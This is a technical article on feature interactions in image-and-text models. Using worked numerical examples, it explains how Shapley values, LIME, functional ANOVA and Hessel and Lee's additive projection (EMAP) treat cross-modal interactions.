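# Feature interactions in multimodal models and the reliability of explanations of single predictions

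## Explaining one prediction of a model that reads images and text

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes several kinds of input, called modalities, at once, such as a photograph with its caption or a chest X-ray with a doctor's notes. *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Liang, Zadeh and Morency, 2022) defines a modality as a way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon, so speech from a microphone and readings from a touch sensor also count.

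Large models that read images and text are hard to inspect from the inside, so researchers have built many methods that explain a single prediction after the fact. Most of these methods produce an additive explanation, which gives each part of the input a number so that the numbers sum to the model's output. This works when each part raises or lowers the output regardless of the others, but much less well when the output depends on a combination of parts, because the effect of a combination does not belong to any one part. This effect is called an interaction, and it is the portion of the output that no sum of separate effects reproduces. Images paired with text are an obvious place to look for interactions, because people often combine a picture and a sentence to mean something that neither means alone.

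### A meme and four scores

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz et al., 2020) gives an example that the field has used ever since. The sentence "love the way you smell today" and a photograph of a skunk are each harmless, but printing the sentence on the photograph creates an insult. The insult disappears if roses replace the skunk, or if the skunk stays and the text becomes a remark about how skunks smell.

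Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, write a model that handles such pairs as a function $f(t,v)$, where $t$ is the text and $v$ is the image. The function's value is a score, or logit, which is the number the model gives a class before a final step turns it into a probability. As an invented example, suppose a classifier with one score, for "hateful", gives the skunk meme 0.9. It gives 0.1 to the text alone, to the image alone, and to an empty input with neither. A second classifier also gives 0.9 to the whole meme and 0.1 to the empty input, but it gives 0.5 to the text alone or the image alone.

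| Input | Combining classifier | Adding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Text alone | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Image alone | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The combining classifier raises its score only when the text and image appear together. The adding classifier raises its score by 0.4 for the text and by 0.4 for the image, whether or not the other is present. If a wildlife page posted the skunk photograph with no caption, the combining classifier would give the post 0.1 and the adding classifier would give it 0.5. This difference matters to anyone choosing a threshold for removing posts.

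### Taking parts of the input away

The classifier requires an image, so scoring "text alone" means putting a substitute in the image's place, such as a black picture, a blurred one, or an image from another example. The substitute is called the reference input, or baseline, and substituting it is called masking. Different baselines can give different scores, so the table above describes the classifier together with one choice of baseline.

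The features of an explanation are the units that someone masks. In the meme example these are the whole text and the whole image, but they can be much smaller. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) use single words for text and "super-pixels" (connected patches of similar pixels) for images, which they remove by greying them out. The choice of units limits what an explanation can express. As they point out, if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of present and absent patches will explain the label, because the sepia is in all of them.

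A coalition is a set of features that stay in place while the reference replaces the rest. Write $f(S)$ for the score when only the coalition $S$ stays. Two features make four coalitions, one for each row of the table, and twenty features make just over a million. That is too many scores to read, so an explanation method summarises them, usually as one attribution per feature, a number for that feature's share in the prediction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods fit this description and differ in three choices: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results.

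The simplest summary records how much the output drops when each feature is removed on its own. For the combining classifier, removing either the text or the image lowers the output by 0.8. These drops add up to 1.6, twice the difference between the outputs for the full meme and the empty one. The same procedure can also underestimate the features' effects. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, imagine asking a person who understands logic for the value of "1 OR 1". The answer is still 1 if only one input is hidden, so removing one at a time wrongly makes both look irrelevant, even though together they determine the answer.

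### The Shapley value

The usual remedy is to look at every coalition. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a model, the features are the players and the score is what they produce. Start from the reference input, put the features back one by one in some order, and note how far the score moves when feature $j$ arrives. The average of that movement over all orders is the Shapley value:

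$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[f(S_R\cup\{j\})-f(S_R)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $R$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders, and $S_R$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in $R$.

Two features can come in two orders. In the combining classifier, the text leaves the score at 0.1 if it comes first, a change of 0, and raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 if it comes second, a change of 0.8. The average change is 0.4, and the same calculation gives 0.4 for the image. In the adding classifier, the text raises the score by 0.4 whether it comes first (0.1 to 0.5) or second (0.5 to 0.9), so the average is also 0.4, and the image gets the same value.

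So two classifiers that work quite differently receive identical explanations. No slip in the arithmetic is responsible, and no cleverer averaging would get round it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko set out the four conditions that only the Shapley value meets:

- The attributions add up to the total change in the score.
- Features with the same effect in every coalition get the same attribution.
- A feature that never changes the score gets zero.
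- If a game is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

For the meme, the total change is 0.8 in both classifiers, and text and image are interchangeable. Any method that satisfies the first two conditions must therefore assign 0.4 to the text and 0.4 to the image in each case.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method of Ribeiro and colleagues. It makes many copies of one input with random features masked, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one. The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

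$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $z$ is a masked copy, and $z'$ is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros for features present and absent. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation short, for instance by capping the number of words in it.

The linear model has only four copies of the meme to fit. If all four count equally, the best fit has coefficients of 0.4 for the text and 0.4 for the image, for both classifiers. The fit is exact for the adding classifier but misses each of the combining classifier's four scores by 0.2, giving the full meme 0.7 where the classifier gives 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this misfit on the masked copies and showing it to the user, who would not learn of it from the coefficients alone.

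Weighting by closeness, with 1 for the intact meme, 0.5 for each half-masked copy and 0.25 for the empty one, raises the combining classifier's coefficients to about 0.53 each and leaves the adding classifier's at 0.4. But a reader with only one explanation still cannot tell whether 0.53 comes from a combination or from parts that each add 0.53.

The two methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, that the regression returns Shapley values with one particular choice of weights and no penalty. Those weights are infinite for the intact input and the empty one, so the linear model must match both exactly, and all its error is on inputs with only some parts removed. With these weights, the explanation for the combining classifier implies a score of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 for the text alone, but the classifier's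 actual score is 0.1.

### What the two 0.4s leave out

One more number separates the classifiers. Take the score for both parts, subtract the score for each part alone, and add back the score for neither (the two subtractions have removed that starting level twice, once too often):

$$f(\{t,v\})-f(\{t\})-f(\{v\})+f(\varnothing)$$

This joint effect is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 for the combining classifier and 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0 for the adding classifier. It equals the effect of the text when the image is present minus the effect of the text when the image is missing.

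Štrumbelj and Kononenko also proved that the Shapley value can be found by working out a separate contribution for every group of features and then splitting each group's contribution equally among its members. In the combining classifier, the text and the image each contribute 0 alone, and the pair contributes 0.8, which is split into 0.4 for the text and 0.4 for the image. In the adding classifier, each contributes 0.4 alone and the pair contributes 0. In the "1 OR 1" puzzle, the pair's contribution is negative. If a hidden input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected answer with both hidden is 3/4, so revealing either input adds 1/4. Revealing the other then adds nothing, so the pair contributes −1/4 and each input ends up with 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

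Negative joint effects can hide a feature's influence from an explanation. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues construct an admissions rule that depends only on an applicant's gender $g$ and department $d$, each coded as 1 or −1, with the score $g+d-2dg$. An applicant with $g=1$ and $d=1$ scores 0 and is rejected. Changing only the gender or only the department would raise the score to 2, and the applicant would be admitted. Yet the Shapley values for gender and department are both 0 for this applicant, because the separate effects and the joint effect cancel in the average. An auditor who looked only at the attributions would conclude that gender played no part in the rejection.

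### One input, many inputs, and the data

The joint effect of 0.8 describes what a classifier did with one meme. Claims about what the classifier generally does, or about what the data require, need different evidence.

An explanation of one prediction is local, or instance-level, while an explanation of a model's behaviour over many examples is global, or dataset-level. Hessel and Lee work at the dataset level, testing whether a model's use of interactions makes it more accurate over a set of labelled examples. Their results may reveal very little about a given prediction. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify four types of blood-forming cell from RNA and protein measurements. Interactions between the two modalities made up at most 1.9% of the networks' behaviour over the whole dataset, but two common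 cell types supplied 93.5% of the training data. For predictions of a rare type, the B-lymphocyte progenitor (97 of 7,132 cells), the network's probability rose on average from 0.007 to 0.529, and the interaction accounted for 0.45 of that rise. These figures are averages over a class, so they do not establish how much the interaction contributed to the prediction for a particular cell.

The interactions in a model also differ from the connections in its data. Liang and colleagues say that connections between modalities exist in the data, while interactions arise only when something processes the modalities together to produce a response. A model can fail to use a combination that is needed to interpret the data correctly. Kiela and colleagues filled their test set with altered memes, like the skunk turned to roses, so that neither text nor image alone would suffice. In 2020 their text-only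 model got 62.8% of it right and their best multimodal model only 69.5%, against 84.7% for trained people. A model can also combine inputs when the data contain no pattern to learn. When Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network on random data, interactions made up 57.8% of its behaviour, though it could do no better than chance.

Even the Shapley value can describe either the model or the data, depending on how one fills in the missing features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. If the stand-in values are chosen without regard to the remaining features, body mass index gets an attribution of zero, as it should for a model that never receives it. If the stand-in values follow the correlations in the data, body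 mass index gets credit because it varies with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues do not think either result is wrong. A biologist searching for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the data, while a refused loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model handled that application.

Many people are in the applicant's position. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model enough to deploy it from trusting a prediction enough to act on it, and a doctor treating a patient has to decide whether to act on a prediction. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a system that takes an X-ray and clinical notes and reports pneumonia, although the clinician finds no sign of it in the X-ray. The system ignored the X-ray and relied on the phrase "common cold", but it seems to have used both inputs because one tool highlights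 regions of the lungs and another highlights words in the notes. Knowing that the system uses X-rays properly for most patients wouldn't help the clinician judge this prediction. Masking the X-ray would have revealed the problem, and additive scores would be enough to show it. For example, if the model's score is 0.1 with neither input, 0.9 with the notes alone, 0.1 with the X-ray alone and 0.9 with both, the Shapley values are 0.8 for the notes and 0 for the X-ray.

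Equal attributions are less helpful to a developer who has one error to fix. Suppose that a harmless meme scores 0.9 and the explanation attributes 0.4 to the text and 0.4 to the image. If the classifier adds the separate effects of text and image, the caption alone scores 0.5, and the developer should find out why a harmless caption raises the score so much. If the classifier responds only to the combination, neither the caption nor the picture is a problem by itself, and the developer should look at the training examples that put the two together.

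## Additivity and interaction defined

The joint effects of 0.8 and 0 describe one meme, measured against one stand-in for each missing part. Calling a whole model additive is a stronger claim, because it covers every text and image the model could receive. Hessel and Lee call a model multimodally additive if its score splits into a function of the text and a function of the image:

$$f(t,v)=f_T(t)+f_V(v)$$

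If no two functions manage this for every pair, the model is multimodally interactive.

An additive model can be complex. $f_T$ could be a large language model that handles negation and sarcasm, and $f_V$ could be a deep vision network. But a given image always changes the score by the same amount, whatever text accompanies it. The simplest example is a linear model trained on concatenated text and image features, since its weighted sum splits into a text part and an image part.

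### Three tests

Take two texts, $t$ and $t'$, and two images, $v$ and $v'$, and score all four pairings. The second difference is

$$\Delta=f(t,v)-f(t',v)-f(t,v')+f(t',v')$$

This is the joint effect from the meme example, with $t'$ and $v'$ as the stand-ins. For an additive model, every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so $\Delta$ is zero. The converse also holds. Fix $t'$ and $v'$, and suppose that $\Delta$ is zero for every $t$ and $v$. Then

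$$f(t,v)=f(t,v')+\big[f(t',v)-f(t',v')\big]$$

The first term depends only on the text and the bracket only on the image, so the model is additive. A single non-zero $\Delta$ therefore proves that a model is interactive, but a single zero rules out interaction only for the four pairings used to compute it. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) picture the four pairings as the corners of a rectangle and the scores as heights above them. $\Delta$ is zero when a plane passes through all four heights.

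If the inputs are numbers, dividing $\Delta$ by the rectangle's area and shrinking the rectangle towards a point gives the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial t\,\partial v$. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, say that two numeric variables interact if the square of this derivative is above zero on average. For categorical variables, they use differences like $\Delta$ instead. The two tests agree for a smooth function, because integrating the mixed derivative over a rectangle gives that rectangle's $\Delta$.

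The mixed derivative and $\Delta$ can disagree for a neural network built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. For example, the mixed derivative of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ is zero everywhere except on the line $x_1+x_2=0$, where it does not exist. But if both inputs move from −1 to 1, the four scores are 0, 0, 0 and 2, so $\Delta$ is 2. *MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes second derivatives as necessary and sufficient for finding interactions between modalities, which is true for smooth functions but not for this one. The usual solution is to smooth the network first. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus, and *SmoothHess* (2023) blurs the whole network with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) average. Both methods give derivatives of the smoothed function rather than the original network, and those derivatives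 depend on the amount of smoothing.

The functional ANOVA decomposition (the name comes from "analysis of variance") uses averages instead. Let text and image vary independently, so that any text can meet any image, and write

$$f(t,v)=\mu+a(t)+b(v)+g(t,v)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all pairs. The main effect $a(t)$ is the average score of text $t$ over all images, minus $\mu$, and $b(v)$ is the same thing for an image. The interaction is the remainder:

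$$g(t,v)=f(t,v)-\mathbb{E}_{v'}f(t,v')-\mathbb{E}_{t'}f(t',v)+\mu$$

For any fixed image, $g$ averages to zero over the texts, and for any fixed text, over the images. The decomposition is unique if every non-constant term averages to zero over each of its inputs. Averaging both sides over all pairs then leaves only $\mu$, averaging over images alone leaves $\mu+a(t)$, and averaging over texts alone leaves $\mu+b(v)$. These averages determine $\mu$, $a$ and $b$, and therefore $g$.

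Without the condition, effects can move freely between the terms while the predictions stay the same. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) examined a model of Californian house prices whose raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the highest prices in the Pacific Ocean. When they moved the averages from the interaction into the main effects, the high prices in the ocean disappeared and the model's predictions did not change.

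Averaging $\Delta$ over randomly drawn $t'$ and $v'$ also gives $g$, so if $\Delta$ is always zero, $g$ is too. For a smooth function whose input combinations can all occur, the three tests classify the same models as additive, but they can give different sizes for the same interaction.

With more than two features the decomposition has a term for every group $S$. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give the formula for independent inputs:

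$$f_S(x_S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_T=x_T\big]$$

For two features, this is the same as the formula for $g$. For three features, it is an alternating sum of eight averages, which leaves only the part that cannot be written as a sum of functions of two features each.

### The reference changes the amount

Suppose that $t$ and $v$ are bits, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and that the model multiplies them: $f(t,v)=tv$. The input to explain is $t=v=1$, with a score of 1.

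The score is 0 at the reference, where both bits are zero, and stays 0 when either bit alone is switched on. Both main effects are therefore 0, and the interaction is 1.

If we instead average over independent fair bits, one of the four pairs scores 1, so $\mu=1/4$. Fixing $t=1$ raises the average to 1/2, so $t$ has a main effect of 1/4, as does $v$. The score is 1, and the mean and the two main effects sum to 3/4, so the interaction is 1/4.

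More generally, if each bit is 1 with probability $p$, the four terms are $p^2$, $p(1-p)$, $p(1-p)$ and $(1-p)^2$.

| Reference | Starting level | Effect of $t$ | Effect of $v$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent fair bits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independent bits, each 1 in 90% of cases | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Each row adds up to 1 and describes the same function at the same input. The Shapley values also change, from 1/2 for each bit in the first row to 3/8 in the second, because each bit's value is its main effect plus half the interaction.

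The combining classifier has the score $0.1+0.8\,tv$, so its interaction for the full meme is 0.8 measured against the empty input and 0.2 measured against fair bits. The equally weighted LIME fit described earlier also missed each of the classifier's four scores by 0.2, because that fit is the closest additive function over four equally likely inputs and its error is the ANOVA interaction.

Changing the reference never creates an interaction in an additive model, because $\Delta$ is zero for any reference values. But it can hide an interaction in a model that has one. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ at the point (1, 1), $\Delta$ is 2 with a reference of (−1, −1) but 0 with a reference of (0, 0), because the function adds its inputs when both are between 0 and 1.

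Everyday names for interactions, such as "cooperation", also depend on the reference. When the reference is zero, AND looks like pure cooperation, with no main effects and an interaction of 1, while OR has main effects of 1 and 1 and an interaction of −1. Lengerich and colleagues point out that when the reference is an average over fair bits, both functions are an XOR pattern ("exactly one of the two") plus main effects. At $t=v=1$, both then have main effects of 1/4 and 1/4, and the interaction is 1/4 for AND and −1/4 for OR.

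The same thing happens with real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending and guides bail decisions in the United States. When they changed the distribution over which they averaged, the main effects changed in size and occasionally in sign. They argue that the right distribution is the one the data come from, though they concede that nobody knows it exactly. That distribution suits claims about how a model behaves across such data. A single reference may be better for explaining what a particular caption added to a particular photograph, as long as the explanation states the reference.

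### The scale changes it too

Nonlinearity and interaction are easy to confuse. The function $t^2+\sin v$ is nonlinear in both inputs but additive, so it has no interactions. Friedman and Popescu built an artificial target that included a wave-shaped effect of one variable, some linear effects, and products of several variables. Their estimation error was 0.58 with linear effects only, 0.43 once they allowed curves in single variables, and 0.18 once they also allowed interactions.

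A curved function creates an interaction when it is applied to a sum of features. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the example $\sin(x_1+x_2)$, which cannot be written as a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. Nearly every classifier that reports probabilities applies a curved function of this kind as its last step. For two classes, it is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns a score $s$ into a probability.

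Suppose the scores are 0 for neither part, 2 for the text alone, 2 for the image alone and 4 for both. They add exactly. The probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and their joint effect is

$$0.98-0.88-0.88+0.50=-0.28$$

The first part raises the probability by 0.38 and the second by only 0.10, because the curve flattens near 1. The text and image can correctly be described as independent contributors on the score scale and as redundant on the probability scale.

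Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with trials of two treatments. If 10% of patients respond when given neither drug, 50% when given either drug alone and 90% when given both, the three measures of interaction set out in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* give different results. On the difference scale, the interaction is $0.9-0.5-0.5+0.1=0$. On the odds scale there is also none, because the combined effect is exactly the product of the separate ones. On the ratio scale there is an interaction, because each drug alone multiplies the response rate by 5 but the two together multiply it by only 9, where 25 would mean no interaction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. For the effect to be constant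 on both scales, the two single-drug rates would need the same sum and the same product as the rates for neither drug and both drugs. The two pairs of rates would then be identical, and one of the drugs would have no effect.

Whether researchers report an interaction can depend on the scale they use. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions between sex and polygenic scores, which sum up many small genetic influences on a trait. The interaction for height was highly significant in centimetres ($p=2\times10^{-29}$) but not on a logarithmic scale ($p=0.09$). A variant that makes everyone 1% taller adds more centimetres to men, who are taller on average, but it adds the same amount to the logarithm of height in both sexes. Across 32 traits, they found 188 significant interactions with sex, of which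 23% lost significance on the log scale and 46% lost it on at least one of the power scales they tried.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps outputs in the same order. Costantino and colleagues give the example of the XOR pattern, where a factor raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another. No such rescaling can make those two effects equal. The interaction in the combining classifier also remains, because the text has no effect without the image and a positive effect with it, and rescaling cannot turn no effect into a positive one. Rescaling would change only the size of the interaction.

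Neither log-odds nor probability is always the better scale for finding interactions. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. These probabilities are often close to 1, where even large changes in evidence barely affect them. Removing one of two redundant cues might lower the log-odds (the score, for a two-way answer) from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. In tests with planted rules, explaining the log-odds recovered OR pairs more reliably when probabilities were near their limits, but explaining the probability did better on AND pairs. On natural text, the log-odds had no consistent advantage.

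### What counts as one feature

For example, a sentiment model might add a text score $f_T$ to an image score. The text score is 0 for an empty text, −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1.5 for "not good". If each word is a feature, the two words have a joint effect of $-1.5+0.5-2+0=-3$, larger in magnitude than either word's own effect. If the whole text is one feature, the words are never scored separately, and the explanation contains only a main effect of −1.5 for the text. The words still interact inside $f_T$, and the model is still multimodally additive.

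Coarse features can also hide interactions between modalities. Against a fixed reference, the joint effect of a two-word text and an image is the sum of three terms: the joint effect of the first word and the image, that of the second word and the image, and any effect that needs all three. If these terms are 1, −1 and 0, they sum to zero. An explanation that treats the text as one feature and the image as another would then show no interaction for this input, even though the image changes the effect of both words.

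Splitting features too finely causes the opposite problem. Delaunay mentions the blood pressure reading "68/40", which language models often break into several pieces. Because the reading only has its meaning as a whole, the effect of one word can become an interaction among fragments. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, warn of a similar problem when analysts replace one categorical variable with several yes/no variables. A colour that can be red, green or blue becomes three bits, and the coding creates "fictitious interactions" among them. For an image, neither single pixels nor the whole picture is an obviously correct unit, so an explanation has to state which units it used.

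### Correlated inputs

Two inputs can be correlated without interacting, as in $t+v$ when the bits $t$ and $v$ always match, and they can interact while independent, as in the XOR of two independent bits. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, found that common measures of a feature's importance for prediction mix what the feature contributes alone with the effects of interactions and correlations. They derived a way to separate the three.

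However, correlation between variables makes interactions harder to identify. Suppose the true function is $x_1^2$ and $x_2$ almost always equals $x_1$. A model that learns $x_1x_2$ will predict almost perfectly but contain an interaction that the true function lacks. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious. Their method builds rules from decision trees and discourages spurious interactions by favoring splits on variables a tree has already used. The interaction in $x_1x_2$ is still a real property of that model, and it will matter for inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

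When inputs depend on each other, the simple averages above no longer isolate the interaction, so the ANOVA decomposition needs a new condition. Ferrere and colleagues trace the decomposition for independent inputs to Hoeffding (1948) and its extension to dependent inputs to Stone (1994) and Hooker (2007). The extended version requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own inputs. The terms are still unique if the inputs fill a box-shaped region and their probability density stays between two positive bounds. For categorical inputs, it is enough that every combination has some chance of occurring, but uniqueness can fail if some never occur. For example, if two bits always match, $tv$, $t$ and $v$ are equal on every possible input, so a pure interaction and a main effect of either bit describe the model equally well.

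Hessel and Lee avoid this by pairing texts with images from other examples. Their answer is unique, but it depends partly on how the model scores pairs that never occurred in the data.

### Additive scores and additive decisions

Many models turn a score into a decision, such as removing a post whose score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the combining and adding classifiers both remove the full skunk meme and keep the other three versions. An additive score can therefore produce a decision that depends on the combination of text and image. With a threshold of 0.3, the adding classifier would also remove the text alone and the image alone.

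There are 16 Boolean functions of two bits $t$ and $v$, one for each way of assigning 0 or 1 to the four possible inputs. Only six are exactly additive: always 0, always 1, $t$, $v$, not $t$ and not $v$. But 14 of the 16 can be computed by applying a threshold to an additive function. For example, AND is 1 when $t + v$ exceeds 1.5, and OR is 1 when it exceeds 0.5. The two exceptions are XOR and its opposite, XNOR ("both or neither"). XOR would need an additive function whose values are above the threshold at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and at or below it at (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is impossible because the first two values of any additive function have the same total as the last two.

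The figure of 14 out of 16 comes from Hessel and Lee's toy study of what additive models can compute. They gave each modality $n$ bits, let $f_T$ and $f_V$ be any functions, and trained the models on every possible input, so the models did not need to generalise. With two bits per modality, additive models could still match many non-trivial rules. With three bits, they drew over 5 million random logical circuits, and additive models fitted none perfectly.

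This is less surprising given how few rules a threshold on $f_T(t)+f_V(v)$ can reproduce. It can reproduce a rule if and only if no two texts and two images form an XOR or XNOR pattern. With two bits per modality, 6,902 of the 65,536 possible rules meet this condition, or about one in ten. With three bits, about one in 67 million do. Random circuits don't produce every rule equally often, so these shares are only a guide to what Hessel and Lee should have seen.

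An additive model might still approximate a circuit that it cannot fit perfectly. Hessel and Lee tested this by drawing 10,000 random circuits of each size and trying two additive approximations. One was the projection method they use on real models. The other was AdaBoost, which combines many decision trees, with each tree restricted to the bits of one modality. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It fell quickly for both approximations as the number of bits grew, while AdaBoost without the restriction fitted every circuit perfectly. The experiment shows limits on what additive models can compute, but not how often those limits affect real tasks, because random circuits need not resemble the rules that connect real captions and photographs to their labels.

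## The closest additive model over a dataset

Hessel and Lee argue that comparisons between models are weak evidence that a model uses interactions. A model that can combine text and images may beat a simpler model without that ability only because it reads text better, its developers tuned it for longer, or they drew a lucky random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training).

Newer work supports them. In *The Importance of Encoder Choice*, Koloiarov, Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues (2026) compared TIP, an elaborate model for images and tables, with a simple one on seven datasets. When the simple model used basic preprocessing for its tables, TIP did better on three datasets, tied on three and did worse on one. When the simple model used a stronger table encoder (the component that turns a table row into features), the two models tied on all seven.

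Hessel and Lee's alternative, the empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), needs only one trained model. It replaces the model's scores with those of the closest additive model. If this lowers accuracy, the interactions were helping the model predict correctly.

### Row mean plus column mean minus grand mean

Take $N$ labelled examples, usually the test set, and run the model on every text with every image. Most of these $N^2$ pairings never occurred in the data. Arrange the scores in a table with a row for each text and a column for each image. The projected score for text $i$ with image $j$ is

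$$\hat f(t_i,v_j)=\frac1N\sum_{k}f(t_i,v_k)+\frac1N\sum_{k}f(t_k,v_j)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{k,l}f(t_k,v_l)$$

The first term is the row mean, which depends only on the text, and the second is the column mean, which depends only on the image. Both include the model's average score, so the formula subtracts that average once. With several classes, each has its own table, and the predicted label is the class with the highest projected score.

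The closest additive model is the functional ANOVA decomposition without its interaction term, with averages over the texts and images in the dataset. One equation in Hessel and Lee's paper adds the grand mean, but their algorithm and worked example subtract it. The interaction formula in *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is consistent with subtracting it.

Hessel and Lee's worked example has three texts and three images. A score above zero means a positive label. Each cell below shows the model's score, then the projected score.

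| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 → −0.80 | 0.3 → 0.07 | −0.2 → −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 → 1.23 | 3.0 → 2.10 | 1.1 → 1.57 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 → 0.17 | −0.1 → 1.03 | 0.7 → 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Column mean | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The real examples are on the diagonal. The second projects to 1.63 + 1.07 − 0.60 = 2.10, so its interaction is 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9. The other two scores move from −1.3 to −0.8 and from 0.7 to 0.5. No real example's predicted label changes, so accuracy stays the same whatever the true labels are. Yet interactions make up 34% of the variance of the nine scores. The largest is −1.13, for the mismatched pair of text 3 and image 2, which is the only one of the nine pairs whose predicted label changes.

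Adding the grand mean instead of subtracting it would give the first example a value of 0.4 rather than −0.8 and flip its label.

### Why no other additive model is closer

"Closest" means having the smallest total squared error over all $N^2$ cells. Write $f_{ij}$ for the model's score, $\tau_i$ for the number an additive model gives text $i$, and $\phi_j$ for the number it gives image $j$. The task is to minimise

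$$\sum_{i,j}(f_{ij}-\tau_i-\phi_j)^2$$

The derivative with respect to $\tau_i$ is zero when the errors in row $i$ sum to zero. The derivative with respect to $\phi_j$ gives the same condition for column $j$. The total is a convex function of the $\tau_i$ and $\phi_j$, so any values that meet all these conditions minimize it.

EMAP meets these conditions. Along each row, the column means average to the grand mean, which the formula subtracts, so the projected scores have the same mean as the model's scores. The errors in the row therefore sum to zero. In the example, the errors for text 2 are −0.43, 0.90 and −0.47. The same argument works for columns.

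Suppose another additive table also meets the conditions. The difference between the two tables is additive, and its rows and columns all sum to zero. The rows of an additive table differ only by constants, so if they all sum to zero, they are identical. Each column then repeats a single number, which must be zero because the column sums to zero. So the two tables are the same. Hessel and Lee reach this result using the rank of a matrix. They note that the sums $\tau_i + \phi_j$ are unique but the separate text and image numbers are not, since adding a constant to every $\tau_i$ and subtracting it from every $\phi_j$ leaves the sums unchanged.

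The proof depends on the mismatched pairs. If EMAP fitted only the $N$ real examples and no text or image appeared twice, an additive model could match every score by giving each text its pair's score and each image a score of zero. There is a separate dispute over whether a model's scores for unnatural pairs deserve any weight. The mismatched pairs also add a lot of computation, since 500 examples require 250,000 scores. For larger test sets, Hessel and Lee suggest repeating the projection on random samples of about 500.

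### Tasks built to need both inputs

Hessel and Lee first checked that EMAP lowers accuracy when a task requires interactions between the inputs. They drew pairs of random vectors with 100 coordinates each and labelled each pair by the sign of its dot product, leaving out pairs whose dot product was near zero. They then used two random matrices to turn one vector in each pair into a "text" with 1,000 coordinates and the other into an "image" with 2,000. Neither vector alone helps predict the label.

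On this task, where chance accuracy is 50%, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8% after projection. The accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM) with a polynomial kernel, which can multiply features together, fell from 99.6% to 49.4%. A linear model, which is already additive, scored 52.8% both before and after.

The algebra explains the collapse. If a model's score is exactly $t\cdot v$, and $\bar t$ and $\bar v$ are the average text and image vectors, the projected score is

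$$t_i\cdot\bar v+\bar t\cdot v_j-\bar t\cdot\bar v$$

The average of many random vectors is close to zero, so the additive part of the score is also close to zero. The interaction, $(t_i-\bar t)\cdot(v_j-\bar v)$, contains nearly all of the original score.

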